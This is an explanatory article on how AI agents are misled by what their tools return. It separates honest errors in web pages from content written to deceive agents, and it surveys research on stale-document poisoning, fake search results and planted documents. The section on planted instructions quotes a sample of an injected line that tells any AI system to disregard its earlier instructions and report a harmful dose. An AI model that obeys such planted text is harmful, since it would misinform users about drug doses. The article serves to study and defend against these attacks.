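# Honest error and deliberate deception in what AI agents read from their tools

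## What are the two ways a tool's output can be untrustworthy?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes several steps toward a goal, calling tools and acting on what they return. It is usually built around a large language model, and its tools are programs the model can call, such as a web search, a database query or an email client. A person might ask an agent to find and buy the cheapest flight, or to look up how much of a medicine an adult can safely take. For either task, the agent has to rely on text that it did not write and often cannot check.

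A tool's output can mislead an agent in two ways. Its author may have made a mistake or let a page go out of date, without thinking about who would act on it. Or the author may have chosen the words to influence what a reader does next. Security engineers have separated these two problems for decades, and the distinction matters for agents because a safeguard that works well against mistakes can be useless against an attacker.

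### Tools, and what they add to an agent

A checkable tool returns answers that the agent can easily verify. If a tool returns the prime factors of a large number, the agent can multiply them and compare the product with the original. The agent can also rerun a proof checker, a program that tests every step of a formal proof. An open-world tool returns content written by outside parties, which the agent cannot fully verify. The term follows the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to tools, whose documentation gives web search as an example of an open world and a memory tool as an example of a closed one. In a post on these labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) explained that a tool without a label counts as open-world by default, and advised developers to treat whatever counts as external for a given tool as possibly untrusted.

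A closed tool's output can still be hard to check. For example, a hospital's internal price list is closed to outsiders, but an agent may have no easy way to find an error in it. A closed tool can also come to contain outside content. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) points out that an attacker's text can persist across sessions once a model copies it into its memory. A tool's label may also be wrong, because it comes from the same server that supplies the tool.

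A tool also amplifies an agent, letting it do more than it could alone. *Capability Amplification* (Christiano, 2016) describes the general idea of building a stronger policy (a rule that maps inputs to outputs) by running a weak one many times, with the help of any other tools available. In its example, a question-answering system does not know whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person breaks the question up, learns from the system that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar, and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. If the sugar figure had come from a web page where a misplaced decimal point made it 200 grams, the same procedure would lead to the wrong answer, salt, even though every step of the reasoning was sound.

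So the question about any tool is whether the agent stays as safe with it as it was without it. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of the training scheme that Christiano built on this idea, says the scheme succeeds only if the amplifying step "robustly preserves alignment", meaning that a system that acted as its user wanted still does so once it has help. There is reason to hope for this in the scheme because the helpers are copies of a system trained to act as a human assistant would. Any component that nobody trained must also be built to preserve alignment. The open web is not made up of such copies, and it was not built to preserve alignment.

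*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* objects that "preserving alignment" is not a valid concept, and notes that informal accounts of amplification and distillation usually give the amplified system more important or more general tasks than its predecessor had. The same applies to agents with tools. A model that answers a dosing question from memory can be wrong, but a model that looks up the dose and then orders the tablets has a larger task, and good behaviour on the smaller task is weak evidence of how it will behave on the larger one.

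### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

The classic statement of the contrast comes from cryptography. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham (1995) asked why engineers kept finding errors in cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges by which machines on a network prove who they are. A protocol may have only two to five messages, yet a flaw in one that Needham had helped design in 1978 stayed hidden for seventeen years. They explained that a hostile opponent can alter the messages at will, so the designer is in effect programming what they called Satan's computer, whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

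In one of their cases, a large British bank encrypted each customer's PIN and stored it on the card's magnetic strip, so that cash machines could check it while the mainframes were busy overnight. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A thief with a card-encoding machine put someone else's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN and withdrew the victim's money. Wear on the strip would hardly ever have produced that combination, so a bank that planned only for worn cards would have had little reason to worry about it.

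Anderson and Needham mentioned "Murphy's computer" as the more common problem but barely described it. The name alludes to Murphy's law, that whatever can go wrong will. In *Why Computers Are Insecure*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (1999) equated programming Murphy's computer with safety engineering, which keeps things from failing in the presence of random faults. Security engineering has to cope with an intelligent adversary who forces the faults, choosing when and how they happen. In his *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, Schneier (2001) added that such an adversary does so "again and again". A random fault that harms one user in a thousand will keep harming about that proportion, but an adversary who finds the same fault can trigger it for every user within reach.

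### A definition

To state the contrast exactly, let θ be the fact the agent needs, such as the correct dose of a drug. Let x be the content the tool returns and π the agent's decision rule, so that π(x) is what the agent does after reading x. L(π(x), θ) is then the user's loss from that action when the truth is θ.

A **noisy source** draws x from a probability distribution P(x | θ) that takes no account of π. The errors can be common. They can be worse for rare drugs than for familiar ones, and they can grow as pages age. All the definition excludes is that the agent's way of deciding, or what would harm its user, has any influence on the content. The right measure of the risk is the expected loss:

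R_noisy(π) = E[ L(π(x), θ) ], with x drawn from P(x | θ)

An **adversarial source** has an author who can publish any x in some set X, and who receives a payoff U(π(x), θ) from what the agent does. The author picks the content that pays best:

x* = the x in X that maximizes U(π(x), θ)

Here π sits inside the choice of x, so when a developer changes the agent's rule, the best content for the author changes too. An average over past content therefore gives no guarantee about the next page. Since the user rarely knows U, the measure to plan by is the worst the author could do:

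R_adv(π, θ) = the maximum of L(π(x), θ) over all x in X

This is an upper bound on the harm, because the content that earns a fraudster the most may do less harm than the most harmful content in X. A fraudster who wants the agent to buy tablets, for example, doesn't particularly want to poison the buyer. The most profitable content is also the most harmful when the author's gain rises with the user's loss.

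Some invented numbers show how far apart the measures can lie. Say the correct dose is 10 mg and anything above 20 mg does harm. Out of a hundred honest pages, 98 give 10 mg, one gives 25 mg from a guideline since withdrawn, and one gives 100 mg because of a misplaced decimal point. An agent that repeats the figure on whichever page it finds will do harm in 2 percent of lookups. Its developer adds a check that rejects every figure above 50 mg, and the rate falls to 1 percent. Now take an author who wants the agent to recommend a harmful dose, and whose page the agent reads. Without the check, 100 mg works. With the check, 45 mg works. The developer has halved the expected loss, and the attacker still succeeds every time. (If harm grows with the size of the overdose, the check does achieve something here, because it caps the dose.)

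Much depends on what X includes. Anderson and Needham had in mind an opponent who controlled the whole network. A web page's author normally controls little beyond that page and must also get the agent to read it, although Greshake and colleagues noted that attackers could use search engine optimization, which pushes pages up the search rankings, to help with that. If an agent gives a dose only when the drug regulator's own record agrees with the page, the worst case is less severe, so long as the page's author cannot also alter the record. Anderson and Needham urged designers to be explicit about their starting assumptions, and for an agent the most important assumption to write down is what X includes.

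### Selection, not falsehood

Neither definition depends on whether the output is true. The page with the withdrawn guideline is false and dangerous, but it is an honest error. Satire is deliberately false, yet it also counts as noisy because its author doesn't intend anyone to believe it, even if an agent takes it literally.

The reverse case, in which every statement is true but chosen to mislead, is easier to overlook. Suppose a drug has been through ten trials, three of which happened to go well at a high dose. An author describes those three accurately and omits the other seven so that an agent reading the page will recommend the high dose. In the terms above, a rule against lying has made X smaller, but the author still chooses from it with π in mind. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) counts omitted details and biased viewpoints as means of attack alongside plain lies. It also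 describes fake listings on online marketplaces that warn human shoppers away and exist to catch automated buyers. A person who reads such a listing learns the truth about it, but it is still a trap because its author wrote it with a bot's expected response in mind.

An agent sees the content of a page but not the process that selected it. "The adult dose is 25 mg" reads the same whether it comes from a neglected leaflet or from an attacker. Schlichtkrull judges it extremely difficult to detect malicious intent from a text's surface, and cites research in which human experts did no better than chance. The definitions therefore determine which calculation applies once someone has assumed where the pages come from, but they do not classify the pages themselves.

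### The ground in between

Much of the web fits neither definition neatly. Sellers write product pages to sell, and publishers write articles to rank well in search results. These sources are incentive-shaped, meaning that their writers optimize the content for their own gain without aiming to defeat an agent.

An incentive-shaped source makes errors that lean one way. A company selling a supplement is more likely to overstate its benefits than to understate them, and reading five more sellers' pages will not cancel the slant. But the slant is fairly stable, so a developer can measure it by comparing a sample of sellers' pages with a reliable reference, then allow for it. Expected loss therefore remains a usable measure. This could change if agents come to make many of the purchases. A seller that keeps whichever wording sells best would then keep the wording that works on agents, even if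 it never considered them. Because the agents' decision rule would then affect which wording survives, the page would move toward the adversarial end.

Three properties are enough to grade most sources.

Honest error and deliberate deception differ in whether the author gains from the agent's error. The computer scientist Fred Schneider, in *Schneider on Security*, observes that attackers have an incentive and that the other causes of untrustworthy systems have nothing comparable behind them. Components fail through natural events, and operators' errors depend on their training and interface. Nobody profits when a hospital forgets to update a leaflet, so nobody works to keep the mistake in place or to spread it.

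Deceptive content may or may not be aimed at agents. Ordinary disinformation targets people, but it may also fool an agent that reads it. Schlichtkrull reserves the word "botbait" for disinformation made to fool AI agents, and he expects it to grow, partly because people may have fewer moral qualms about cheating a machine. An author can aim such content at any agent that finds it, at agents built on one family of models, at the agents of one company's employees, or at a single agent. It can also be hidden from people. Greshake and colleagues found that text invisible to the user of a web page could still affect the model reading it.

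Some adversaries adapt, watching the agent's defences or results and revising the content in response. A measurement made against a fixed trap therefore stays valid for longer than one made against an adaptive adversary, who learns from each new defence. Some adaptive adversaries are also patient. Schlichtkrull mentions financial fraudsters who build a reputation for honesty before they exploit it, so a long accurate record is weak evidence that a source is trustworthy if the source has a reason to keep one.

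The drug lookup can be carried through every grade:

| What the agent finds | Does the author gain from the error? | Is it aimed at agents? | Does the author adapt? | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clinic's page with a dose from a withdrawn guideline | No | No | No | Noisy |
| A seller's page that recommends the top of the permitted range | Somewhat, since larger doses use up more tablets | No | Slowly, to sales and search rank | Incentive-shaped |
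| A page with an invented dose, written to deceive patients | Yes | No | Perhaps | Adversarial |
| A page with an invented dose, laid out so that agents will pick it up | Yes | Yes | No | Adversarial |
| The same page, rewritten whenever agents stop repeating the dose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adversarial, with an adaptive adversary |

All five pages in the table could carry the same number, and the patient would suffer the same harm whichever page the agent repeated it from. The pages differ in what the developer can do beforehand. For the clinic's page, it makes sense to find out how often such pages are out of date and to prefer recent ones. Preferring recent pages doesn't help against the last page in the table, because its author can put today's date on it.

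### Planted instructions and false content

An author who wants the agent to give the wrong dose can cause this in two ways, and researchers have studied one far more than the other.

The familiar one is indirect prompt injection, which Greshake and colleagues introduced in 2023. An attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read, hoping the agent will obey them as if they came from the user. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes these instructions as arriving inside a web page, a document, an email, a retrieved record or a tool's response, whereas in a direct injection the attacker types them to the model. The drug page, for example, might contain a line telling any AI system to disregard its earlier instructions and report 45 mg.

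The other means is an attack by content, Schlichtkrull's term for misleading an agent with false, biased or incomplete information. The drug page now states only that a recent revision raised the adult dose to 45 mg, and it contains no instructions. Schlichtkrull illustrates the difference with two advertisements for a £100 airline ticket. One tells the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. The other promises to refund 90 percent of the price after three days. A careful buyer would want to know about the refund, and the promise is an attack only if the seller is lying.

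Planted instructions and false content exploit different weaknesses. Ordinary software keeps its code strictly apart from the data it processes. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) explains that a language model's input has no enforced boundary between the user's instructions and retrieved material, so the model can mistake one for the other. The paper uses "indirect prompt injection" more broadly than most, to mean any planted data that the model mistakes for a different part of its input, with planted instructions as the most representative category. False content can mislead an agent that makes no such mistake. The agent can correctly recognize that a stranger wrote a page, follow only its user's instructions, and still believe a false dose given on that page. A perfect boundary between instructions and data would therefore stop planted instructions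 but not false content.

An agent also can't protect itself by refusing to be persuaded. It consults the web so that what it finds can change what it does, which is why Schlichtkrull calls persuadability a feature. The difficulty is telling which content should change what the agent does.

Both problems can also arise without an attacker. Greshake and colleagues noted that retrieved text had already triggered unwanted behaviour in chatbots by accident, and that search chatbots had made factual mistakes, and even cited one another's errors, without adversarial prompting. Honest web pages often contain wrong numbers but seldom contain instructions addressed to an AI system. A defence can therefore look for planted instructions as text that rarely belongs on a web page, but a planted wrong number looks just like an honest mistake.

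## How badly do honest errors mislead agents?

*Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a production system in which a tool accidentally returned a stored copy of a web server's error page instead of the content the agent had requested. The agent mistook the error page for that content and wrote a confident but baseless analysis. The paper also reports that people reading the output were the first to catch 70 percent of that system's silent failures, which raised no error message.

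The damage an honest error does depends largely on what else the agent reads. One outdated document can make a strong model get most of the medical questions wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly, but an agent that then receives accurate results usually recovers from a single bad one.

### One outdated document

Language models are trained on text collected up to some date, and they are less accurate about recent changes than old ones. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested 12 models on medical recommendations that had changed. Most of the models were nearly always right about changes that were years old, but on recent changes GPT-4o was right 76 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 87 percent. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds documents and adds their text to the model's prompt, but this only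 helps if the documents are current.

Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 reversals, cases in which official guidance or rules had changed: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in the policies of online platforms and 60 in software. A typical legal reversal is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies. Each case has a question, the current right answer, the answer that used to be right, and a document supporting each answer. The documents give little more than a year and the approach recommended at the time. Each derives from a dated official source, so none is a forgery.

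The measure leaves out mistakes the model would have made anyway. Let E be the set of questions that a model answers correctly with no document. The poisoning rate is then

P = (questions in E that the model gets wrong after reading the outdated document) / (all questions in E)

An unclear answer counts as wrong. If a model answers 50 questions correctly and then gets 20 of them wrong after reading outdated documents, its rate is 40 percent. The rate excludes questions the model failed from the start.

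The neutral prompt included the document and its year but no instructions on how to use it. On the medical questions, a small Llama model (8 billion parameters) lost 30 percent of its correct answers and a small Qwen model (7 billion) lost 37 percent. Ahmed and colleagues then added an instruction to follow the document wherever it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. The losses rose to 66 percent for Llama and 75 percent for Qwen. For each model, the instruction made another 19 answers wrong and corrected none.

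A developer who adds retrieval to keep a model up to date has a good reason to write this instruction, even if it looks careless in hindsight. Given current documents and the same instruction, six open models corrected between 97 and 100 percent of the medical answers they had got wrong unaided, and no correct answer turned wrong. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the same trade-off for tools in general. A model's readiness to revise can correct its weak beliefs, but it can also overwrite strong and correct ones. The damage occurs mostly where the model already had better support for its answer than the tool was likely to provide.

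Outdated documents did harm in every domain, though much less in software than in medicine. For the Llama and Qwen models, the table shows the results when they were told to follow the document.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39 of 51 (76%) | 34 of 55 (62%) | 17 of 48 (35%) | 20 of 37 (54%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47 of 55 (85%) | 33 of 54 (61%) | 12 of 48 (25%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
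| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 of 56 (66%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 11 of 38 (29%) | 20 of 48 (42%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58 of 64 (91%) | 26 of 75 (35%) | 7 of 42 (17%) | 21 of 51 (41%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 74 of 83 (89%) | 12 of 46 (26%) | 2 of 18 (11%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |

Neither a model's size nor its knowledge reliably protected it from these errors. In medicine, the larger Llama lost a greater share of its correct answers than the smaller one. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92 percent of the questions in each domain correctly by itself, but lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers to a single outdated document. The paper doesn't give the wording of GPT-5.5's prompt, so an instruction to follow the document may account for part of that loss. Its samples outside medicine are too small for more than a rough comparison.

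These rates measure what happens once an outdated document has reached the model, not how often a search returns one. Suppose that 5 percent of lookups return an outdated page, and that the model then loses 30 percent of the answers it knew. It would lose 1.5 percent of them overall. This average is a fair guide to the risk because the source is noisy in the sense defined earlier, so outdated pages turn up on the questions where a wrong answer would do the most harm only by chance.

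The experiment also gave models no evidence except one sentence and their own memory. An agent that can inspect the subject seems to do better. *ToolGate* (2026) examined agents that use tools to answer questions about images, using errors that the tools made in ordinary operation. In 309 cases, the agent had the right answer before the call and the tool was wrong. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9 percent), even though it still had the image. An AI model judged which tool outputs were wrong, so the count is approximate.

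### Why a date does not solve the problem

The obvious response to stale documents is to show the model the date. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on 50 reversals for which official sources state when the old recommendation stopped applying. They gave each model the same document, question and answer options twice, changing only the date on which it was supposed to be answering. The old recommendation was still in force on the earlier date but had lapsed by the later one, so a model that used the dates properly would switch from the old answer to the new one.

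The large Qwen model made this switch in 6 of the 50 cases, and the large Llama in 7. When the researchers added a statement of when the recommendation stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 cases, whether the statement was a sentence or a small table. Llama switched in 47 with the sentence and all 50 with the table. The small models also improved but remained far from reliable.

A publication date shows only when advice was written, and advice from 2015 may still hold after advice from 2023 has lapsed. Given an expiry date, a model only has to compare it with the current date, which large models do well. In the two large models, Ahmed and colleagues also copied the internal state at the words giving the current date from one prompt into the other, and the model's preference moved most of the way to the other answer. Copying the state at the document's own date had almost no effect. So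 the models can act on a date when they have an expiry date to compare it with, but ordinary web pages rarely give one.

Developers also can't assume that a model able to flag outdated documents will discount them when answering questions. In another test, the small Llama model labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When the researchers asked it the medical questions and told it to follow the document, it still failed on 35 of the 53 whose answers it had known. The labels and the answers came from separate prompts, so this doesn't show a model knowingly repeating bad advice within one response.

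A developer can instead try to filter documents before the model reads them. Ahmed and colleagues built a collection with one current and two outdated documents for each case, and a re-ranker, a program that reorders search results. Its score for a document is

score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions superseding earlier advice

With correct dates, the re-ranker lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10 percentage points for Qwen-7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine. Even the largest drop, from 64 to 54 percent, left most of the problem in place. Without dates, the reductions were small and one rate rose slightly. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never put the current document first in any domain and did worse than a search that ignored dates. A website that stamps today's date on every page could cause the same failure without intent to deceive.

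### When the collection changes

Even if every document stays exactly as it was, an agent's answers can change because the search index has grown. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, held the model, prompt and retrieval method fixed and expanded a collection of web text from one part to seven. The system answered 400 questions twice at each size. The repeats matter because language models vary from run to run, and a changed answer may have nothing to do with the documents. Ning and Li therefore subtracted the disagreement between runs on the same collection from the disagreement between runs on different ones:

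excess change = 21.125% − 10.875% = 10.25 percentage points

On 40 of the 400 questions, the system gave one answer in both runs with the small document collection and a different answer in both runs with the large one. For example, when asked to name Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, it answered the *Devastator* with the small collection and the *Executor*, which is a correct answer to a slightly different question, with the large one.

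Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points over the same expansion. Out of 800 comparisons, 46 went from matching the reference answer to not matching it, and 34 went the other way. In one of the improvements, the system first answered that it did not know an actor's name and later gave the name correctly. The effect was much smaller on a second set of 200 questions, with five stable changes. Ning and Li tested a system that searches once and answers, so the effect on agents that take many steps is unknown. Still, if a developer measures an error rate and then lets the index grow, the rate may stay roughly the same while the errors move to different questions, so a user who checked an answer last month can rely on that check less than the steady average suggests.

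### One bad result among good ones

An agent usually makes several tool calls, which considerably changes how badly errors mislead it. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, started from runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The researchers replaced a tool output on which the answer depended with a corrupted version, then let the agent continue from that point with uncorrupted tool outputs. They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of corruption.

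Of the judged runs, 87.5 percent still ended with the correct answer. Recovery depended most on the model. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94 to 98 percent of cases, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71 to 78 percent. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or plainly irrelevant, but they usually failed to notice when it was fluent and wrong.

Most of the recoveries were silent. In 54.8 percent of judged runs, the agent reached the right answer without acknowledging that something it had read earlier was wrong. This may not matter to the user, who still gets a correct answer, but it matters a good deal to anyone trying to keep the system reliable. The record of such a run contains no warning about the faulty tool, and it may not show whether the agent rejected the bad result or found another route to the answer.

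One wrong output did little harm in the HotpotQA test, whereas one outdated document made GPT-5.5 lose nearly nine in ten of its correct medical answers. The main reason is probably that the HotpotQA agent keeps searching after the error, and every later result is uncorrupted. If a corrupted page gives the wrong birthplace for a film director, the next page may give the right one. In the stale-document test, the model reads one document and answers, so it sees nothing later that could contradict it. Prior knowledge can't explain the gap, since the stale-document measure counts only answers the model already knew. The experiments also differ in other ways, including the models and the type of question, and the HotpotQA runs had the advantage of starting with questions the agent had already answered correctly.

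### Noise designed to be difficult

A third result appears to show heavier losses from noise. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added faults to existing sets of tasks and tested 24 models. Some faults were in the user's requests. Others were in the tools, which could fail to run, return incomplete or incorrect data, or bury the useful part under irrelevant text. With noisy tools, the success rate of GPT-5.2 with thinking enabled fell from 0.81 to 0.61 on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and from 0.49 to 0.37 on questions that require searching. Extended reasoning gave no general protection, and reasoning models often treated the noise as meaningful and built an elaborate argument around it.

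The way the researchers produced this noise makes it hard to read as a measure of honest error. They studied logs of real interactions to decide which kinds of fault to include. A language model then generated the faults, and they tuned its prompt, θ, against a reference agent, giving OpenAI's o3 as an example of the kind of model they used:

θ* = the prompt that most reduces the reference agent's performance, provided the task can still be solved

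Wang and colleagues then froze the prompt and used it for every model. Their generator differs from a noisy source, as defined earlier, because it reflects how one agent decides. They expected the results to carry over to other agents. Using the generator this way is like writing a page to mislead AI agents in general and never revising it.

The drop from 0.81 to 0.61 therefore probably overstates what the same number of ordinary faults would do. Excluding faults that made a task impossible has the opposite effect, because real faults can make tasks impossible. If o3 was the agent the faults were tuned against, the tuning doesn't seem to have made them especially hard for it, since o3 fell from 0.70 to 0.57 on the same tasks, a smaller loss than GPT-5.2's. AgentNoiseBench is better evidence about faults chosen to be difficult than about those an agent meets by chance.

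### Which errors agents recover from

An honest error is easiest to survive when it is obvious, when it stands alone, and when better evidence follows it.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared how often agents notice obvious and subtle tool errors. It introduced one fault into each multi-step task and let every later call work normally. When the tool returned an explicit error, such as a timeout, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials. When it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent, they did so in 58.8 percent. The second figure somewhat overstates their ability to spot wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of trials where the call had succeeded. Adding a line to the prompt that asked the agent to check every result made no measurable difference in the two models that received it.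 Reasoning models noticed fewer faults than their non-reasoning counterparts.

Agents struggle mainly to diagnose a faulty tool, and they do much better once the fault is explained to them. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) retested agents on tasks they had failed because of a faulty tool, giving them either a brief explanation of the fault or extra rounds of computation without one. GPT-5.4-Mini reached an accuracy of 0.84 with the explanation and 0.52 with the extra computation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.775 and 0.535.

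An agent can easily notice an error and still fail the task if there is no way around it. Kraishan's agents noticed a missing tool as reliably as a timeout, but their runs with a missing tool reached the same final state as a normal run only 39.9 percent of the time, whereas two normal runs of the same task matched 63.3 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues likewise found that tools failing to run at all did more damage than any other tool fault.

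A one-time fault is less dangerous than a persistent one. After a single corrupted value, Kraishan's agents matched a normal run's final state 60.4 percent of the time, which is within ordinary variation. But the comparison covers only the state of the simulated environment, so an agent that booked the right flight and told its user the wrong price would still count as a match. On the web, other sites may also have copied an error, in which case an agent that reads another page would only see the same error again.

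Better evidence helps only if the agent receives it. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built tasks in which a tool gives a plausible but wrong result on its first call and the right one if the agent calls again. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell from 77 percent without faults to 5.75 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 71.25 to 6.75 percent. When the tool was permanently wrong, the rates were about as low, at 6 and 9 percent. A prompt that warned of tool failures and outlined how to recover raised success on the one-off faults to 27.75 percent for Claude and 43.25 percent for Gemini.

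The agents that Zhu and colleagues tested did far worse than the ones answering HotpotQA questions, although in both experiments accurate information was available after a single error. The HotpotQA agents still had searches to make, so honest results could reach them even if they suspected nothing. Zhu's agents had no reason to repeat a request unless they doubted a plausible result. An agent that looks up a dose, finds a believable figure on an outdated page and stops there is in the same position. If its task also included consulting the drug regulator's record, it could catch the mistake without suspecting the page. Someone who writes a false article for that particular question can deliberately make the figure believable, which nobody does with an honest mistake.

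## What changes when content is written to mislead the agent?

An honest error on a page does harm only if the agent comes across the page, believes the error, and acts on it in a case where being wrong matters. These conditions coincide only by chance when nobody is trying to mislead the agent, but an author who wants to mislead it can try to make each one more likely.

The gains multiply. For a given question, let e be the chance that the agent reads the misleading page, p the chance that it then accepts the false claim, and c the chance that acting on the claim does serious harm. Then

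chance of serious harm = e × p × c

In the earlier example, an agent meets an outdated page in 5 percent of its lookups and believes it 30 percent of the time. If one in ten of the resulting wrong answers is dangerous, serious harm follows 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.15 percent of lookups. If someone trying to mislead the agent picks a question on which any wrong answer is dangerous, gets a page into half of the lookups on it, and makes the page twice as believable, the figure for that question is 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 30 percent. The risk is 200 times as high, although no single factor grew more than tenfold.

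Someone writing to mislead an agent can choose content to increase its exposure (e), plausibility (p), or consequence (c).

### Getting the page in front of the agent

Even when no one is attacking the agent, pages are often designed to rank well in search. Content farms stuff low-value articles with keywords to climb the rankings, and *SafeSearch* (2025) studied how such sites turn up among 8,933 websites drawn from the top ten Google results for its queries. The paper also compared an agent's answers with and without a search tool. In most instances that the researchers reviewed by hand, searching made the agent more inclined to acknowledge risky medical treatments, often because it had found unreliable pages such as anecdotal blogs. The pages an agent reads are therefore a poor sample of the web, because publishers can make a rare kind of page common in search results.

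In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) measured how a single false page at the top of the search results affects an agent. They had a language model generate four miniature webs about invented people, organizations and events, so no model could have learned the answers in training. The webs contained 77 sites and 15,476 articles in total. They also dropped any question that GPT-5 answered correctly without tools in at least two of four attempts. That left 587 questions, each with an exact answer that several independent articles supported. The agent could open any article and run searches, each of which returned ten titles with snippets and domain names. It had up to 100 rounds of tool use, far more than it needed.

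In the ordinary condition, Shah and Ozgur made 43 percent of the sites low in credibility, and the articles included specific, plausible falsehoods such as made-up studies and figures. In the hostile condition, they added an article that contradicted the truth on the question's topic and placed it first in the results of the agent's first search. Every truthful article remained available. Each model answered every question ten times, giving 5,870 attempts per condition.

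| Model | Correct, ordinary condition | Correct, with one false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

Two smaller models scored close to zero in both conditions, so they reveal nothing about the effect.

The agents hardly searched more with the false article in place, averaging 6.61 tool calls instead of 6.45, although more searching would have turned up articles that contradicted it. They also stayed confident. The average gap between GPT-5's stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 30 to 64 percentage points. If that gap always reflected overconfidence, GPT-5 was still about 82 percent sure on average while getting 18 percent of its answers right. People scored 98 percent in the ordinary condition and 93 percent with the false article, so the questions were answerable. These human scores come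 from a small sample from one of the four webs.

Each miniature web held nearly 4,000 articles, and the hostile condition added one, so the share of bad pages was practically the same in both conditions. But GPT-5 got two thirds of the questions right without the added article and fewer than a fifth right with it. A developer who carefully measured how much of this web was false would not have predicted that drop.

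The results have several limits. Synthetic prose may be more uniform than real web pages, and the agents had a plain prompt with no advice about checking sources. The false article suited the question, but nobody revised it after seeing how an agent responded, as a persistent attacker could. The models are also old. The strongest, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, and some later models resist manipulated pages much better. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tested 13 newer models on 264 cases each of manipulated web content. Claude Sonnet 4.6 endorsed the manipulated content in none of them, though it noticeably shifted Claude's answer in 8. GPT-5.4-mini endorsed it in 2 cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 56 and Gemini 3 Flash in 83. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but GPT-5's collapse clearly doesn't represent every current model.

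### Passing for an ordinary page

Early methods of planting false documents often produced garbled text, which made the documents easy to spot. Fluent false documents are much harder to spot. In Qian's *SilentRetrieval* (2026), ten people with research experience in language processing rated how suspicious 600 documents looked. A quarter of the documents were honest, and the rest were false ones produced by three different methods. The raters flagged 83.3 percent of the documents from one older method, 56.7 percent from another, and 14.7 percent from the newest, compared with 7.3 percent of the honest documents.

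How much a flag is worth depends on the ratio between those rates. By Bayes' rule,

odds that a document is planted, after a flag = odds before × (share of planted documents flagged / share of honest documents flagged)

For the older method that the raters caught most often, the ratio is 83.3 / 7.3, or about 11. For the newest method, it is 14.7 / 7.3, or about 2. If one document in a thousand is planted by the newest method, a flagged document has only about a two in a thousand chance of being planted.

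Passing inspection is even weaker evidence about whether a document was planted. For the newest method, the ratio among unflagged documents is 85.3 / 92.7, or 0.92, so passing lowers the odds of a plant by only 8 percent, compared with 82 percent for the easily caught older method. Reviewers who learned from garbled fakes would therefore have good reason to trust their judgment, but they would be wrong to keep relying on it against the newest method.

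Even the twofold ratio is uncertain, because it rests on 22 flagged documents against 11, and the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.064). The raters judged how the documents read without researching whether the claims were true. Automated checks were not reliable either. A filter for unnatural wording caught only 8.7 percent of the newest documents, fewer than the human raters flagged, and two trained detectors caught about a third.

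Agents, too, respond to style. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked five agents to judge factual claims after adding false passages in three styles to their search results. They measured how often the agents' verdicts were wrong, excluding cases in which an agent declined to give one. Passages in the flat tone of a news agency misled the agents most, with 54.8 percent of verdicts wrong. The figure was 42.4 percent for formal passages full of citations and statistics, and 36.9 percent for vague rumours. Zhan and colleagues suggest that training has taught agents to distrust text that is obviously meant to persuade them, and that plain-sounding statements don't trigger this distrust.

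The same habits can make an agent reject true claims. The agents rejected true claims 14.5 percent of the time when the wording was scientifically cautious ("results suggest") and 6.8 percent of the time when it was confident. Confident wording made little difference to how often they caught false claims. The samples appear to be small, since the rates for individual models move in steps of about 7 percentage points. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also showed no difference on true claims. If the pattern holds, it favours dishonest authors, because someone inventing a result can choose whichever tone works, while a careful researcher has to hedge when the evidence is weak.

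### Trapping an agent that believes nothing false

Zhan and colleagues also tested an attack that does not depend on persuading the agent of any claim. They gave agents a research task in a network of 9,878 real academic papers and added invented papers whose references led in circles or to dead ends. An agent that followed one of these references could use up its limited tool calls going from one invented paper to the next.

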